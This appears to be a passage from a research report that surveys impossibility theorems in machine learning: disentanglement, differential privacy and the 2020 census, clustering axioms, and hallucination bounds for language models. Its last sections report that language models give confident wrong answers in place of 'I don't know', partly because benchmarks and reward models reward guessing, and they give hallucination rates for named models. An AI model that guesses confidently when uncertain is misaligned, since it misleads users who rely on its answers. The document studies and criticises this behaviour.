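The probability of any combination of *z*₁ and *z*₂ depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂², the squared distance from the centre of the graph. Turning the axes doesn't change that distance, so *u*² + *v*² equals *z*₁² + *z*₂², and *u* and *v* are also independent and follow bell curves. A second drawing program could therefore pick *u* and *v* at random, calculate the size score as (*u* − *v*)/√2 and the position score as (*u* + *v*)/√2, and draw the square. It would produce the same pictures as the first program, with the same probabilities.

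A learner trained only on the pictures cannot determine which program drew them. If it represents each picture by size and position, that representation is disentangled for the first program but mixed for the second, where changing *u* alone changes both size and position. More pictures don't help, because both programs produce the same distribution of pictures.

Most people would call size a more natural factor than "large and towards the right". They bring this preference to the pictures, and a learner has it only if someone builds it in.

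The full theorem covers any two or more independent factors that vary continuously. It shows that they can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old factor, while the overall distribution stays the same. If the factors do not follow a bell curve, a plain rotation may change the distribution. To preserve it, one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

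Locatello and colleagues pointed out that real images may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit, and asked researchers to be explicit about the biases they relied on. In ordinary supervised learning, a bad bias leads to wrong predictions on new labelled examples. In disentanglement, both drawing programs fit every new picture equally well, so no test on unlabelled pictures can reveal the wrong choice. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues similarly note that some simple supervised methods are guaranteed to reach the right answer with unlimited data, while no unsupervised method has that guarantee for disentanglement.

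### The result from 1999

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result twenty years earlier. They worked on independent component analysis, which tries to separate mixed signals, such as voices recorded by several microphones. If each microphone adds up the voices in fixed proportions, one can recover them as long as at most one follows a bell curve. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that this guarantee disappears when the mixing can be nonlinear.

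The reason is that independent components are easy to make. Given any two recorded signals, the first component can be the rank of the first signal among all its values. The second can be the rank of the second signal among its values at the moments when the first signal had the same value. These components are independent whatever the voices were, so finding independent components is no evidence that they are the original voices.

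Locatello and colleagues credit the 1999 result and call their theorem "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. They say its main novelty is an explicit construction of factors that are completely mixed with each other. The earlier theorem had not deterred people from building β-VAEs.

The impossibility result did affect its own field, nonlinear independent component analysis. Locatello and colleagues describe the lack of identifiability as a main bottleneck there, and *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) lists papers from 2003 onwards that got around the result by adding information. Work on VAEs had a different aim. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original theory of VAEs covers how well a model matches the distribution of the images, not whether the hidden variables are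 the true ones. It adds that the β-VAE and its successors had no proof of identifiability.

Researchers also had no agreed definition of disentanglement for a theorem to contradict. They judged their methods on simple images whose factors they knew, and some of the results looked good. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026), a paper by radio astronomers, still credits the β-VAE with first demonstrating that disentangled representations could emerge without labels. Someone who had seen such results could reasonably have supposed that real images lack the strange mixing functions that the 1999 theorem allows. People make the same reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, and it is a good one if the results are reliable.

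### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods based on VAEs. They gave each method six settings for how strongly to enforce its penalty, and ran every combination on seven sets of simple images with 50 random seeds. A seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same network design. They then scored the models with six metrics, each of which compares a model's coordinates with the known factors in a different way.

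On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Such variation would be tolerable if a researcher could train many models and keep the best. But all six metrics require labels or access to the program that generated the images, which someone doing unsupervised learning doesn't have. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as how accurately the model reconstructs images, and found no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the best setting on one labelled dataset and using it on another. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a model picked at random:

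| | Same dataset | Random dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Random metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Only the top left figure is much better than a coin toss, and it applies to someone who already has labels for the dataset.

The study also looked for one of the promised benefits of disentanglement, learning from fewer examples, and did not find that higher disentanglement scores reliably led to it. The researchers advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

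The theorem did not predict these failures, because a method can still work well on these particular images if its inductive biases suit them. The experiment showed that the biases of six leading methods did not reliably suit the images, at least with the settings tried. For someone deciding whether to use a β-VAE, the experiment is probably more useful than the theorem, because it concerns the methods and the sort of images that people used. But it leaves open whether a better method might succeed without labels, and the theorem explains why such a method would have to assume something about the images.

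### Pairs of images

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) replaced single images with pairs that share some of their factors, such as two frames from a video of a robot arm in which only some joints have moved. The method does not require anyone to label which factors changed.

Pairs remove the ambiguity because a rotation mixes what changed with what stayed the same. Suppose two pictures show squares with the same size score, 1, and position scores of 0 and 1. The size coordinate stays constant, but both rotated coordinates change, *u* from 0.71 to 1.41 and *v* from −0.71 to 0. A learner that looks for coordinates that often stay constant within a pair can therefore rule out *u* and *v*.

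The proof assumes that the learner knows how many factors change in each pair, and that the pairs vary enough in which factors they share to tell every factor from the others. Under these and some technical conditions, any model that matches the distribution of pairs must be disentangled. Its coordinates may differ from the true factors in order or scale, but this does not matter to most users.

In practice the number of changes is unknown, so the researchers used a rule of thumb. Their program encodes both images, measures how much each coordinate differs between them, and finds the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences. It treats the coordinates below the midpoint as shared and averages them. This rule always gives the right number if the encoder is already disentangled, but there is no general guarantee that training will produce such an encoder. The researchers trained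 more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robotic platform. They report learning disentangled representations reliably and choosing good models without labels for the factors.

### Auxiliary variables

Khemakhem and colleagues add a second observation to each image, such as its recording time or class. They assume that the hidden factors are independent given this auxiliary variable, and that the factors' distributions change with it.

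In the drawing example, each picture might come with a note of whether it belongs to batch A or batch B. Suppose that in batch A the size score has a variance of 4 and the position score a variance of 1, and that in batch B it is the other way round. Size and position are independent within each batch, but *u* and *v* are not. Their covariance, which would be zero if they were independent, is

(variance of *z*₂ − variance of *z*₁)/2

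This gives −1.5 in batch A and +1.5 in batch B. Rescaling the factors before rotating them could remove the correlation in one batch but would worsen the correlation in the other. Only size and position are independent in both batches.

The auxiliary variable has to change the factors in the right way. If the batches differed only in average size and position, *u* and *v* would still be independent within each batch. In such cases, Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees recovery of the factors only up to a linear transformation. The learner may end up with weighted sums of the (possibly rescaled) factors, such as *u* and *v*.

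Class labels are the most common auxiliary variable, since people collect them to train ordinary classifiers. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues prove that a standard classifier can recover hidden factors up to a linear transformation, if the images of each class cluster around a central point in the space of factors. This result is also too weak to undo the 45-degree rotation. But it may be enough for someone with labels for size, who could use them to find a weighted sum of the classifier's internal coordinates that gives the size.

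### Interventions on causes

Hidden factors often influence each other, as when the position of a lamp affects where shadows fall, but the original theorem assumes that they do not. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines *causal representation learning* as the attempt to recover both the hidden variables and the causal relations between them. Its methods usually rely on data from several environments, each with an intervention on one of the causes.

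Interventions help for much the same reason as pairs. If someone changes how the drawing program chooses sizes but leaves its rule for positions alone, only one rule changes in terms of size and position, but both change in terms of *u* and *v*. A learner can therefore look for the description in which each intervention affects only one rule.

The learner still needs to know what the environments have in common, because comparing them would reveal nothing if everything could change at once. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states this requirement in general form. A change of environment can identify the hidden variables provided that the model restricts which parts of the process may change. One of the theorems it covers also requires a reference situation in which the causes do not influence each other.

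All three approaches are examples of reframing. By August 2026, *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* had cited the 2019 theorem as the reason many successful methods use groups, time or pairs. Locatello and colleagues also wrote in their 2020 paper on pairs that the focus had shifted back to such methods after their theorem. But Hyvärinen had been using time since 2016, and methods for grouped images appeared in 2018, so the theorem strengthened a trend that had already begun.

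### A tunnel with known causes

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether the new methods work on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters between them. The researchers control five causes: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. Turning the filters relative to each other dims the light according to a well-known law of optics, and reflections from their frames show how far each has turned.

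This is much simpler than the computer game scenes researchers often use to test such methods. The pictures also contain enough information to recover all five causes, since an ordinary network trained with labels did so.

The researchers chose one method from each of three families and gave each method the kind of extra information it needs. They then repeated the tests on similar, noise-free data from a simulator. The two numerical scores in the table are different measures, and a perfect score on either would be 1.

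| Method | Extra information | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | An intervention on each cause | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Multiview | Several sensors that share some causes | Recovers the colours but not the filter angles | Little better |
| CITRIS | A time series with a record of interventions | 0.09 | 0.12 |

None of the methods consistently recovered the causes in the real data, and two of the three also failed in the simulation.

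The contrastive method's failure is the easiest to explain. Its code assumes that the same causes always produce the same picture, which was true only in the simulation. The theory can allow for simple noise added to the picture, but the noise in the tunnel comes partly from the flickering of the light source and varies with the filter angles. The theorem's assumptions therefore did not hold in the tunnel, although this theorem guaranteed success under its assumptions instead of ruling it out.

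The other two failures are more puzzling because removing the noise made little difference. One of the multiview method's sensors measured a filter angle almost directly, yet the method did not learn to find that angle in the pictures. Gamella and colleagues suspect some combination of false assumptions and unsuccessful training, and cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. The theorems assume unlimited data and training that finds the best possible solution, so a method with a valid proof of identifiability can still fail when data are limited or training finds a worse solution.

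Three methods are a small sample, and the researchers could test only those whose code they could get. They also left out a step that CITRIS's inventors had used to choose between trained models, because it requires knowing the true causes. This was fair for a test of practical use, but it may have lowered CITRIS's score. However, they searched widely for good settings, reproduced earlier results to check their setup, and consulted the inventors of two of the methods. They corrected some statements in the paper after discussions with Locatello and colleagues, and the corrected version still reports that all three methods failed.

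Gamella and colleagues conclude that the theory is already quite advanced and that researchers should put as much effort into making methods run reliably as into theory. If they are right, the field responded to the theorem by solving the part of the problem it covered and neglecting the rest.

### Scores that mislead

Some of the reported successes may also depend on how researchers measure success. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual metrics in *Who Guards the Guardians?* by building representations whose quality they knew in advance. Every metric failed in at least one common situation.

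The most popular metric, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each true factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. The score can be too high when the factors are themselves correlated. If large squares are nearly always on the right, a coordinate that mixes size and position can correlate strongly with both, so a badly mixed representation can score as high as 0.97. The metric also ignores factors that have no match, so a representation that kept only one factor out of ten could get a perfect score. In other cases the score is too low. An angle stored as a sine and a cosine is fully recoverable, but neither number correlates perfectly with it.

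Even pure noise can do well, because with enough coordinates one of them will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues found a score of 0.83 for a random representation with half as many coordinates as samples. That figure is alarming but not typical. The effect grows roughly as

√(2 ln *m* / *n*)

where *m* is the number of coordinates and *n* the number of samples. For a benchmark with 64 coordinates and 500 samples, this is about 0.13. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates and 300 samples it is about 0.24, which is a more serious problem for people who study the insides of such models, including with sparse autoencoders.

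Another common metric, *R*², measures how well all the coordinates together predict the true factors. It was the most robust in these tests. But in its usual linear form it gives the same score to the true factors and to any reversible linear mixture of them, so it cannot detect the 45-degree rotation.

Joshi and colleagues constructed their representations by formula rather than training them, so their results show what can go wrong with a metric but not how often it has gone wrong. The problems they found mostly cast doubt on high scores. The metric is unlikely to explain the contrastive method's low score of 0.29 in the light tunnel, because the causes in that experiment were correlated, which tends to raise the score of a mixed representation. The same correlation might have inflated the 0.89 in the simulation.

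### Successes on made data

Several papers from 2026 report much better recovery than Gamella and colleagues found. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.95 on synthetic data, compared with 0.23 for Khemakhem and colleagues' method. Part of the gap was to be expected, because the older method assumes that the hidden factors do not influence each other, and in these data they do. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports *R*² scores of 0.96 and above on computer-generated images of objects, in a test designed to satisfy the assumptions of the paper's theorem.

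These results show that the methods can work as proved when the assumptions hold, which is useful to know given the failures in the light tunnel's simulator. They are weak evidence about other data. The first paper used real data, but only to test whether the representation helped with forecasting, and a mixed representation might help just as much.

One reason researchers rely on data made for the purpose is that they must know the true causes to check whether a method has found them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes that labels for these causes are difficult to obtain for real datasets, so it uses simulated videos and images. *CausalVerse* (2025) attempts to improve the simulations with a collection of realistic scenes whose causes are all recorded. Physical devices like the light tunnel are another solution, although their operators still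 choose how the causes relate to each other.

### Unsupervised work under a stated assumption

The theorem does not rule out learning from single unlabelled images if one assumes something about how the factors produce them, and some researchers have continued to do so. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) assumes that each factor changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by the others.

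In the drawing example, size and position have perpendicular effects on the image, meaning that multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero. Moving the square to the right turns some pixels white along its right edge and some black along its left edge, while enlarging it turns pixels white along both. The changes have the same sign on the right and opposite signs on the left, so the products cancel. The effects of *u* and *v* are perpendicular only if a small step in size and a small step in position always change the image by equal amounts. If the amounts differ, the learner can reject the rotation. If they are equal, it has to rely on the shape of the factors' distributions, which is why the proof allows at most one factor to follow a bell curve.

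Simon and colleagues also prove a version for factors that are not independent, provided every combination of values is possible. In their example, the location of a ball on a field can be described either by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition, but on a rectangular field only the first allows each number to take its full range whatever the other is. Requiring every combination is demanding for real data, since a collection of photographs might contain no babies with beards.

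The paper's experiments covered 720 models trained on synthetic data that met its assumptions. Models without the perpendicularity constraint consistently failed to recover the factors, while models with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

Simon and colleagues say their findings "challenge the prevailing impossibility claims". The findings do challenge the belief that the 2019 theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement altogether, but they do not contradict the theorem itself. The theorem places no restriction on how the factors produce the image, and it explicitly left room for inductive biases such as the one Simon and colleagues supply.

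Their work also helps explain why β-VAEs had sometimes looked promising. The usual encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, and earlier mathematical work had shown that this favours perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues used a more flexible encoder but kept the pressure towards independence. The disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one standard set of images and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another. So the original methods seem to have had a useful inductive bias that their inventors did not intend, and the independence they did intend was not enough. Even with that bias the methods were unreliable, as the β-VAE score of 0.53 had a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten seeds.

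Locatello has returned to unsupervised methods too, as senior author of *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that the process that turns factors into images roughly preserves distances, so that a small change in a factor makes a proportionately small change in the image. This rules out the stretching that the general theorem needs and leaves little more than rotations. If the factors are independent and do not follow bell curves, ordinary linear independent component analysis can then find the right rotation.

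The recipe is to train a plain autoencoder and then apply independent component analysis to its coordinates. On four standard datasets, the second step raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, where a higher score means that each coordinate more closely reflects a single factor. The β-VAE scored 0.59. However, Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose between settings, as earlier studies had done, so their comparison shows what the recipe can achieve at its best and doesn't solve the problem of picking a good model without labels.

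Other researchers have changed their methods less. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) praises the 2019 theorem but uses the same kinds of VAE that proved unreliable in the experiment. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the paper claims about the coordinates, since a VAE with mixed coordinates can still be useful for other purposes.

Nelson and colleagues also tried their recipe on a practical problem. Biologists photograph cells after altering a gene to find out whether the alteration had an effect, but pictures from different plates of cells also differ for technical reasons. Nelson's team used the internal coordinates of a large network trained on such pictures to predict whether a cell had been altered, on plates that the predictor had not seen. With the original coordinates, the score averaged 0.690 over six genes, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling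 the coordinates to make them uncorrelated raised the average to 0.717, and independent component analysis then raised it to 0.733.

As a control, they also rotated the rescaled coordinates at random, and the score fell to 0.703. A rotation loses no information, so the difference must come from the choice of axes, which the theorem shows cannot be identified from unlabelled data without an assumption. The gain is modest, and it doesn't prove that the axes match real biological factors, because nobody has a list of those factors to compare them with. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about distances is difficult to test. But a biologist can check whether the method improves predictions on new plates, and can use it for that purpose without knowing whether the assumption is true.

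## The view that a theorem should rewrite the goal: private statistics, clustering and hallucination

Researchers who study disentanglement mostly kept their goal and looked for extra information that would make it reachable. Sometimes the goal is too strong and has to be replaced with a different one. Accepting nearly equal error rates instead of equal ones is a small change of this kind. A more ambitious view is that the theorem shows how to write the new goal. Guo (2026) summarizes this view in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, by claiming that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule".

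### Impossibility results as specifications

For Guo, an impossibility result is a design specification if engineers can calculate where the limit lies from known facts about their system, and if there is a proof of how much performance suffers beyond it and a practical rule for what to do instead. Sorting is one of Guo's precedents. Any method that sorts *n* items by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons, so a programmer who wants something faster should use a method that doesn't compare items, such as sorting numbers digit by digit.

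The thesis's main example is a limit on how many steps a transformer can reason through before its accuracy collapses. For a model with *L* layers and internal width *d*, Guo puts the limit at about

2.74 × ln *L* × √(ln *d*)

which is 27 steps for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Below the limit, the model can reason alone. Up to twice the limit, Guo recommends redundant checks, and beyond that, handing the task to an outside tool such as a planning program. But Guo's proof gives only an upper bound with an unspecified constant. The formula itself comes from fitting a curve to measurements on twelve models, so an engineer who follows the rule is relying on an experiment for the number.

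According to Guo, the approach fails if the definition cannot exclude trivial negative results, or if the other examples turn out to be rules of thumb instead of theorems. An impossibility result whose only lesson is to avoid the problem entirely would weaken the approach, but Guo knows of none in the four areas the thesis covers. Guo also says that a particular specification is wrong if a working system gets past the limit without the predicted drawback.

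The condition about avoiding the problem is easy to meet, because someone can always drop a requirement and call what remains a design rule. A more informative test is whether people wanted the new goal and whether the theorem helped them find it. Privacy is the best case for the view by this test, although Guo's thesis mentions it mainly as an open problem.

### What a useful database cannot promise

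In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from published statistics that they could not have learned without those statistics. In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of this goal.

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a sensitive secret. A database publishes the average height of women of each nationality, and someone knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person learns Gross's height when the averages come out, whether or not Gross is in the database. Without the averages, they would have learned very little.

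The general proof constructs a hint of this kind for any secret. Suppose the secret is the digit 7, and the last digit of a statistic that nobody can predict will be 5. Someone who knows both adds them, drops the tens, and releases the result, 2. The hint is useless alone, because every secret digit remains equally possible. Once the statistic is public, anyone can subtract 5 from 2 and add 10 to the negative result to recover the 7. Longer secrets need more unpredictable digits, but useful statistics contain them, since nobody would learn anything from a statistic that everyone could predict. Dwork also covers statistics with errors, using a technique that extracts the same key from slightly different answers.

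Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, identify this side information as the main obstacle. Cryptographers can keep a similar promise about encrypted messages because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not. With a public database, however, the researcher and the snoop read the same tables.

The hint in the proof is contrived, because whoever writes it already knows the secret. This makes the theorem a worst-case claim, but milder versions of the problem are common. An insurer who reads a study linking smoking to lung cancer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part, so keeping Dalenius's promise would mean not publishing the study.

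### Rebuilding a database from its answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a different kind of limit in 2003. They considered a database that stores one secret bit for each person, such as whether the person has a disease, and answers questions about how many people in a chosen group have it. The answers contain errors meant to protect individuals.

If the answer for every possible group is within *E* of the truth, an attacker can recover all but at most 4*E* of the bits. The attacker only has to find a list of bits consistent with every answer. Among the people this list wrongly marks as ill, the true number of ill people is zero, while the number according to the list is the size of the group. Both numbers are within *E* of the same answer, so the group has at most 2*E* people. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people are wrongly marked as healthy. In a database of 10,000 people with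 errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the bits right.

Nobody could ask about every possible group among 10,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs far fewer questions. It works when the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which here is 100.

This theorem fits Guo's definition better than Dwork and Naor's theorem does. It has a threshold that a database's owner can calculate, severe consequences for falling below it, and an obvious remedy, which is to add more noise or answer fewer questions. Dwork lists it first in the series of papers that developed the techniques for private statistics.

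### A promise about taking part

Dwork's replacement for Dalenius's goal compares two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure *K*, which turns a database into published results, has *ε*-differential privacy if every such pair of databases, *D*₁ and *D*₂, and every set *S* of possible results satisfy

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

So adding or removing one person can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer that consults the results would have a 20% chance of refusing to cover Gross if her record were absent. With her record present, that chance is at most 22.1%.

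An organisation can keep this promise by adding random noise to the figures it publishes. Adding or removing one person changes a simple count by at most 1. If the probability of each error falls by a factor of e^*ε* for every unit of distance from the true count, then moving the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published figure by at most that factor. The average size of the error is 1/*ε*, or 10 people when *ε* is 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters in the count for a city but ruins the count for a street with 20 residents. The values of *ε* for successive releases add up, so an organisation must divide a total privacy budget among its tables. The guarantee is also weaker for groups, and for a family of five the factor is e^(5*ε*).

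The person with the hint can still estimate Gross's height, because the average for Lithuanian women is still public, with a small error. Dwork accepts that "a bad disclosure can still occur" and promises only that a person's own record will not cause it. This is weaker than what Dalenius wanted, but someone running a survey can honestly promise it to a person deciding whether to answer.

Dwork's acknowledgements say that the theorem motivated differential privacy, which is unusually direct evidence that it led to the new goal. The useful clue was that a disclosure can harm Gross even if she is not in the database, which makes it sensible to ask how much difference being in it makes. But the theorem only ruled out one promise, and many weaker promises would have been consistent with it. Dwork also credits Nissim and Adam Smith with work on a closely related definition, and with noticing that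 a whole table of counts needs no more noise per entry than a single count, because each person appears in only one cell. She says that example was pivotal in convincing her that the approach was viable.

### The 2020 census

*Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015), a blog post by two computer scientists, calls differential privacy one of the greatest definitions of the century and praises Dwork's "untiring advocacy" of it. By then the US Census Bureau had used it for a map of commuting patterns, and Google had used it to collect statistics from its Chrome browser. Apple adopted differential privacy in 2016, and the 2020 US census was its largest public test.

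For the 2010 census, the Census Bureau had protected people by swapping some households' records between places. It later tested its published tables with an attack like Dinur and Nissim's, building a hypothetical record for every resident. About 46% of these matched a real record exactly on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. By linking the hypothetical records to commercial data, the Bureau correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. For 2020 it replaced swapping with noise based on differential privacy, but kept state population totals exact.

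Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the Bureau had not compared its attack with guessing. On a block with many residents, a guess that somebody there is a 34-year-old woman will often be right by luck, and their simulation suggested that chance would produce most of the reported matches. Their objection concerns whether the 2010 tables revealed the underlying data to a harmful degree, which only an experiment with a proper comparison can show. It does not affect Dinur and Nissim's theorem, which shows that accurate enough answers to enough questions reveal the data.

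Other critics were more concerned about accuracy. Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested a trial version of the system in 2021 and found that it systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts, which made it hard to draw electoral districts with equal populations. The Bureau has to adjust its noisy counts so that none is negative and the tables add up, which can create systematic errors. Partly in response to such complaints, the Bureau chose a larger privacy budget for the final version. Alabama sued to stop the system, but federal judges declined to block it.

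Kenny and colleagues also found that people could still use the noisy data to predict an individual's race accurately. This objection goes back to Dalenius's goal, because a prediction from a person's name and neighbourhood works even if that person never filled in the form. The researchers who developed differential privacy had openly given up on preventing such inferences. Whether census law requires protection against them is a legal question that neither theorem helps answer.

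The size of the final budget is a more serious problem for the claim that the new goal replaced the old one. For the tables about people that states use to draw districts, the Bureau set *ε* at 17.14, under a slightly relaxed version of the definition. The factor e^17.14 is about 28 million, so the formal guarantee for any one person is very weak. That guarantee describes the worst case, and most people probably have much better protection because the Bureau divided the budget among many tables and places. In this report's terms, the Bureau changed its practice, but the definition still let it decide how much privacy to promise.

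### Axioms for clustering

Clustering means dividing unlabelled items, such as a shop's customers, into groups of similar ones. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method which starts from the distances between items can have three simple properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number, as when converting miles to kilometres, doesn't change the groups.
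- Richness: every possible division of the items is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if items within a group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart.

Suppose a method has all three properties. By richness, some set of distances makes it put every item in its own group. Every pair is then in different groups, so by consistency, increasing those distances cannot change the result. Also by richness, a second set of distances gives a different division. Multiplying the second set by a large enough number makes each distance greater than its counterpart in the first. Scale invariance requires the division to stay the same, but consistency requires every item to be alone, so no method can have all three properties.

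Consistency is the least convincing of the three. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, a mathematical note, shows how an otherwise reasonable method violates it. One version of the method joins any two items whose distance is at most half the largest distance in the data. If three items are all 1 apart, it leaves them separate. If two of them then move until they are 2 apart, half the largest distance becomes 1, and the method joins all three through the item in the middle. The items only moved apart, but some distances became small relative to others, and it is hard to see why a method should have to ignore that. Some readers rejected Kleinberg's framework outright, as in the 2009 blog post *Why I don't buy clustering axioms*.

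In 2008 Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied by applying similar axioms to quality measures, which score any division of the data. Their version of consistency requires only that tightening a division's groups and moving them further apart does not lower its score. In the example, the division that separates all three items may score higher after the move, while the one that puts them together improves even more and becomes the best. Kleinberg's version forbids this because it requires the best division to remain the best. Ackerman and Ben-David proved that their axioms are compatible by giving measures that satisfy all of them.

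This is reframing, and it shows how much can depend on what an axiom is about. It falls short of a design specification because Kleinberg's theorem doesn't measure how much is lost by violating a property, and many quality measures satisfy the new axioms, so someone still has to choose one. People who use clustering also had little reason to change anything. *k*-means, one of the most popular methods, never satisfied richness, because the user chooses the number of groups in advance.

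### Facts that appear once

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which imitates its training text well must hallucinate at a certain rate, even if the text contains no errors.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as who had what for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training text includes 1,000 posts about lunches, and 400 describe a lunch that no other post mentions. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, takes the share of observations seen exactly once as the chance that the next observation will be new. So about 40% of future posts will describe lunches absent from the training text. A model that matches the frequencies of lunches in real text must also describe unseen lunches in about 40% of its posts.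 The training text doesn't show which unseen lunches took place, and the imaginary ones vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that 40% will be false.

The bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text about that often, on average. The proof also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

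Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The bound is low for facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, so invented references must have some other cause. A model can also avoid the bound by giving up calibration. Developers were already doing this when they trained models further after the initial stage of imitating text. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before this further training and less so afterwards. This evidence is only suggestive, since the theorem concerns a different kind of calibration.

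Guo cites the theorem as a recent precedent for the specification view, and it fits quite well. In principle, developers can estimate the share of facts seen once, and the bound then gives the least a model must hallucinate if it stays calibrated. They can respond by relaxing calibration or by making sure important facts appear in the training text more than once.

### Grading that rewards guesses

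Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the imitation stage. They also pointed out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, since it could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and answer everything else with "I don't know". The theorem does not rule out such a system, because it would imitate human text poorly.

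The theorem therefore cannot explain why models still hallucinate after further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that doesn't. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but could still rank it below an answer with minor errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticises the tests for the same reason, along with the reward models used in training, which can score a confident invention above an honest refusal.

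Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. They want this in the established tests because a separate test for hallucination cannot outweigh many others that reward guessing.

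This design rule is sensible, but it comes from the arithmetic of exam scores, in a result whose proof Kalai and colleagues call trivial, rather than from the impossibility theorem. The rule would apply even if models learned every fact in their training text perfectly and were unsure only about other things. The theorem showed that imitation alone produces falsehoods, so a later step has to teach models to hold back.

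### How often models guessed in autumn 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models behave when they don't know a fact. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that a model did not answer correctly, which include partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls this the hallucination rate. The table compares the rates for leading Google and Anthropic models in autumn 2026 with those that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in April:

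| Developer | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude Opus 4.7) | about 57% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% in April, higher than either company's model. The firm removed easy questions in October, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, the models show no common trend towards abstaining when they lack the answer.

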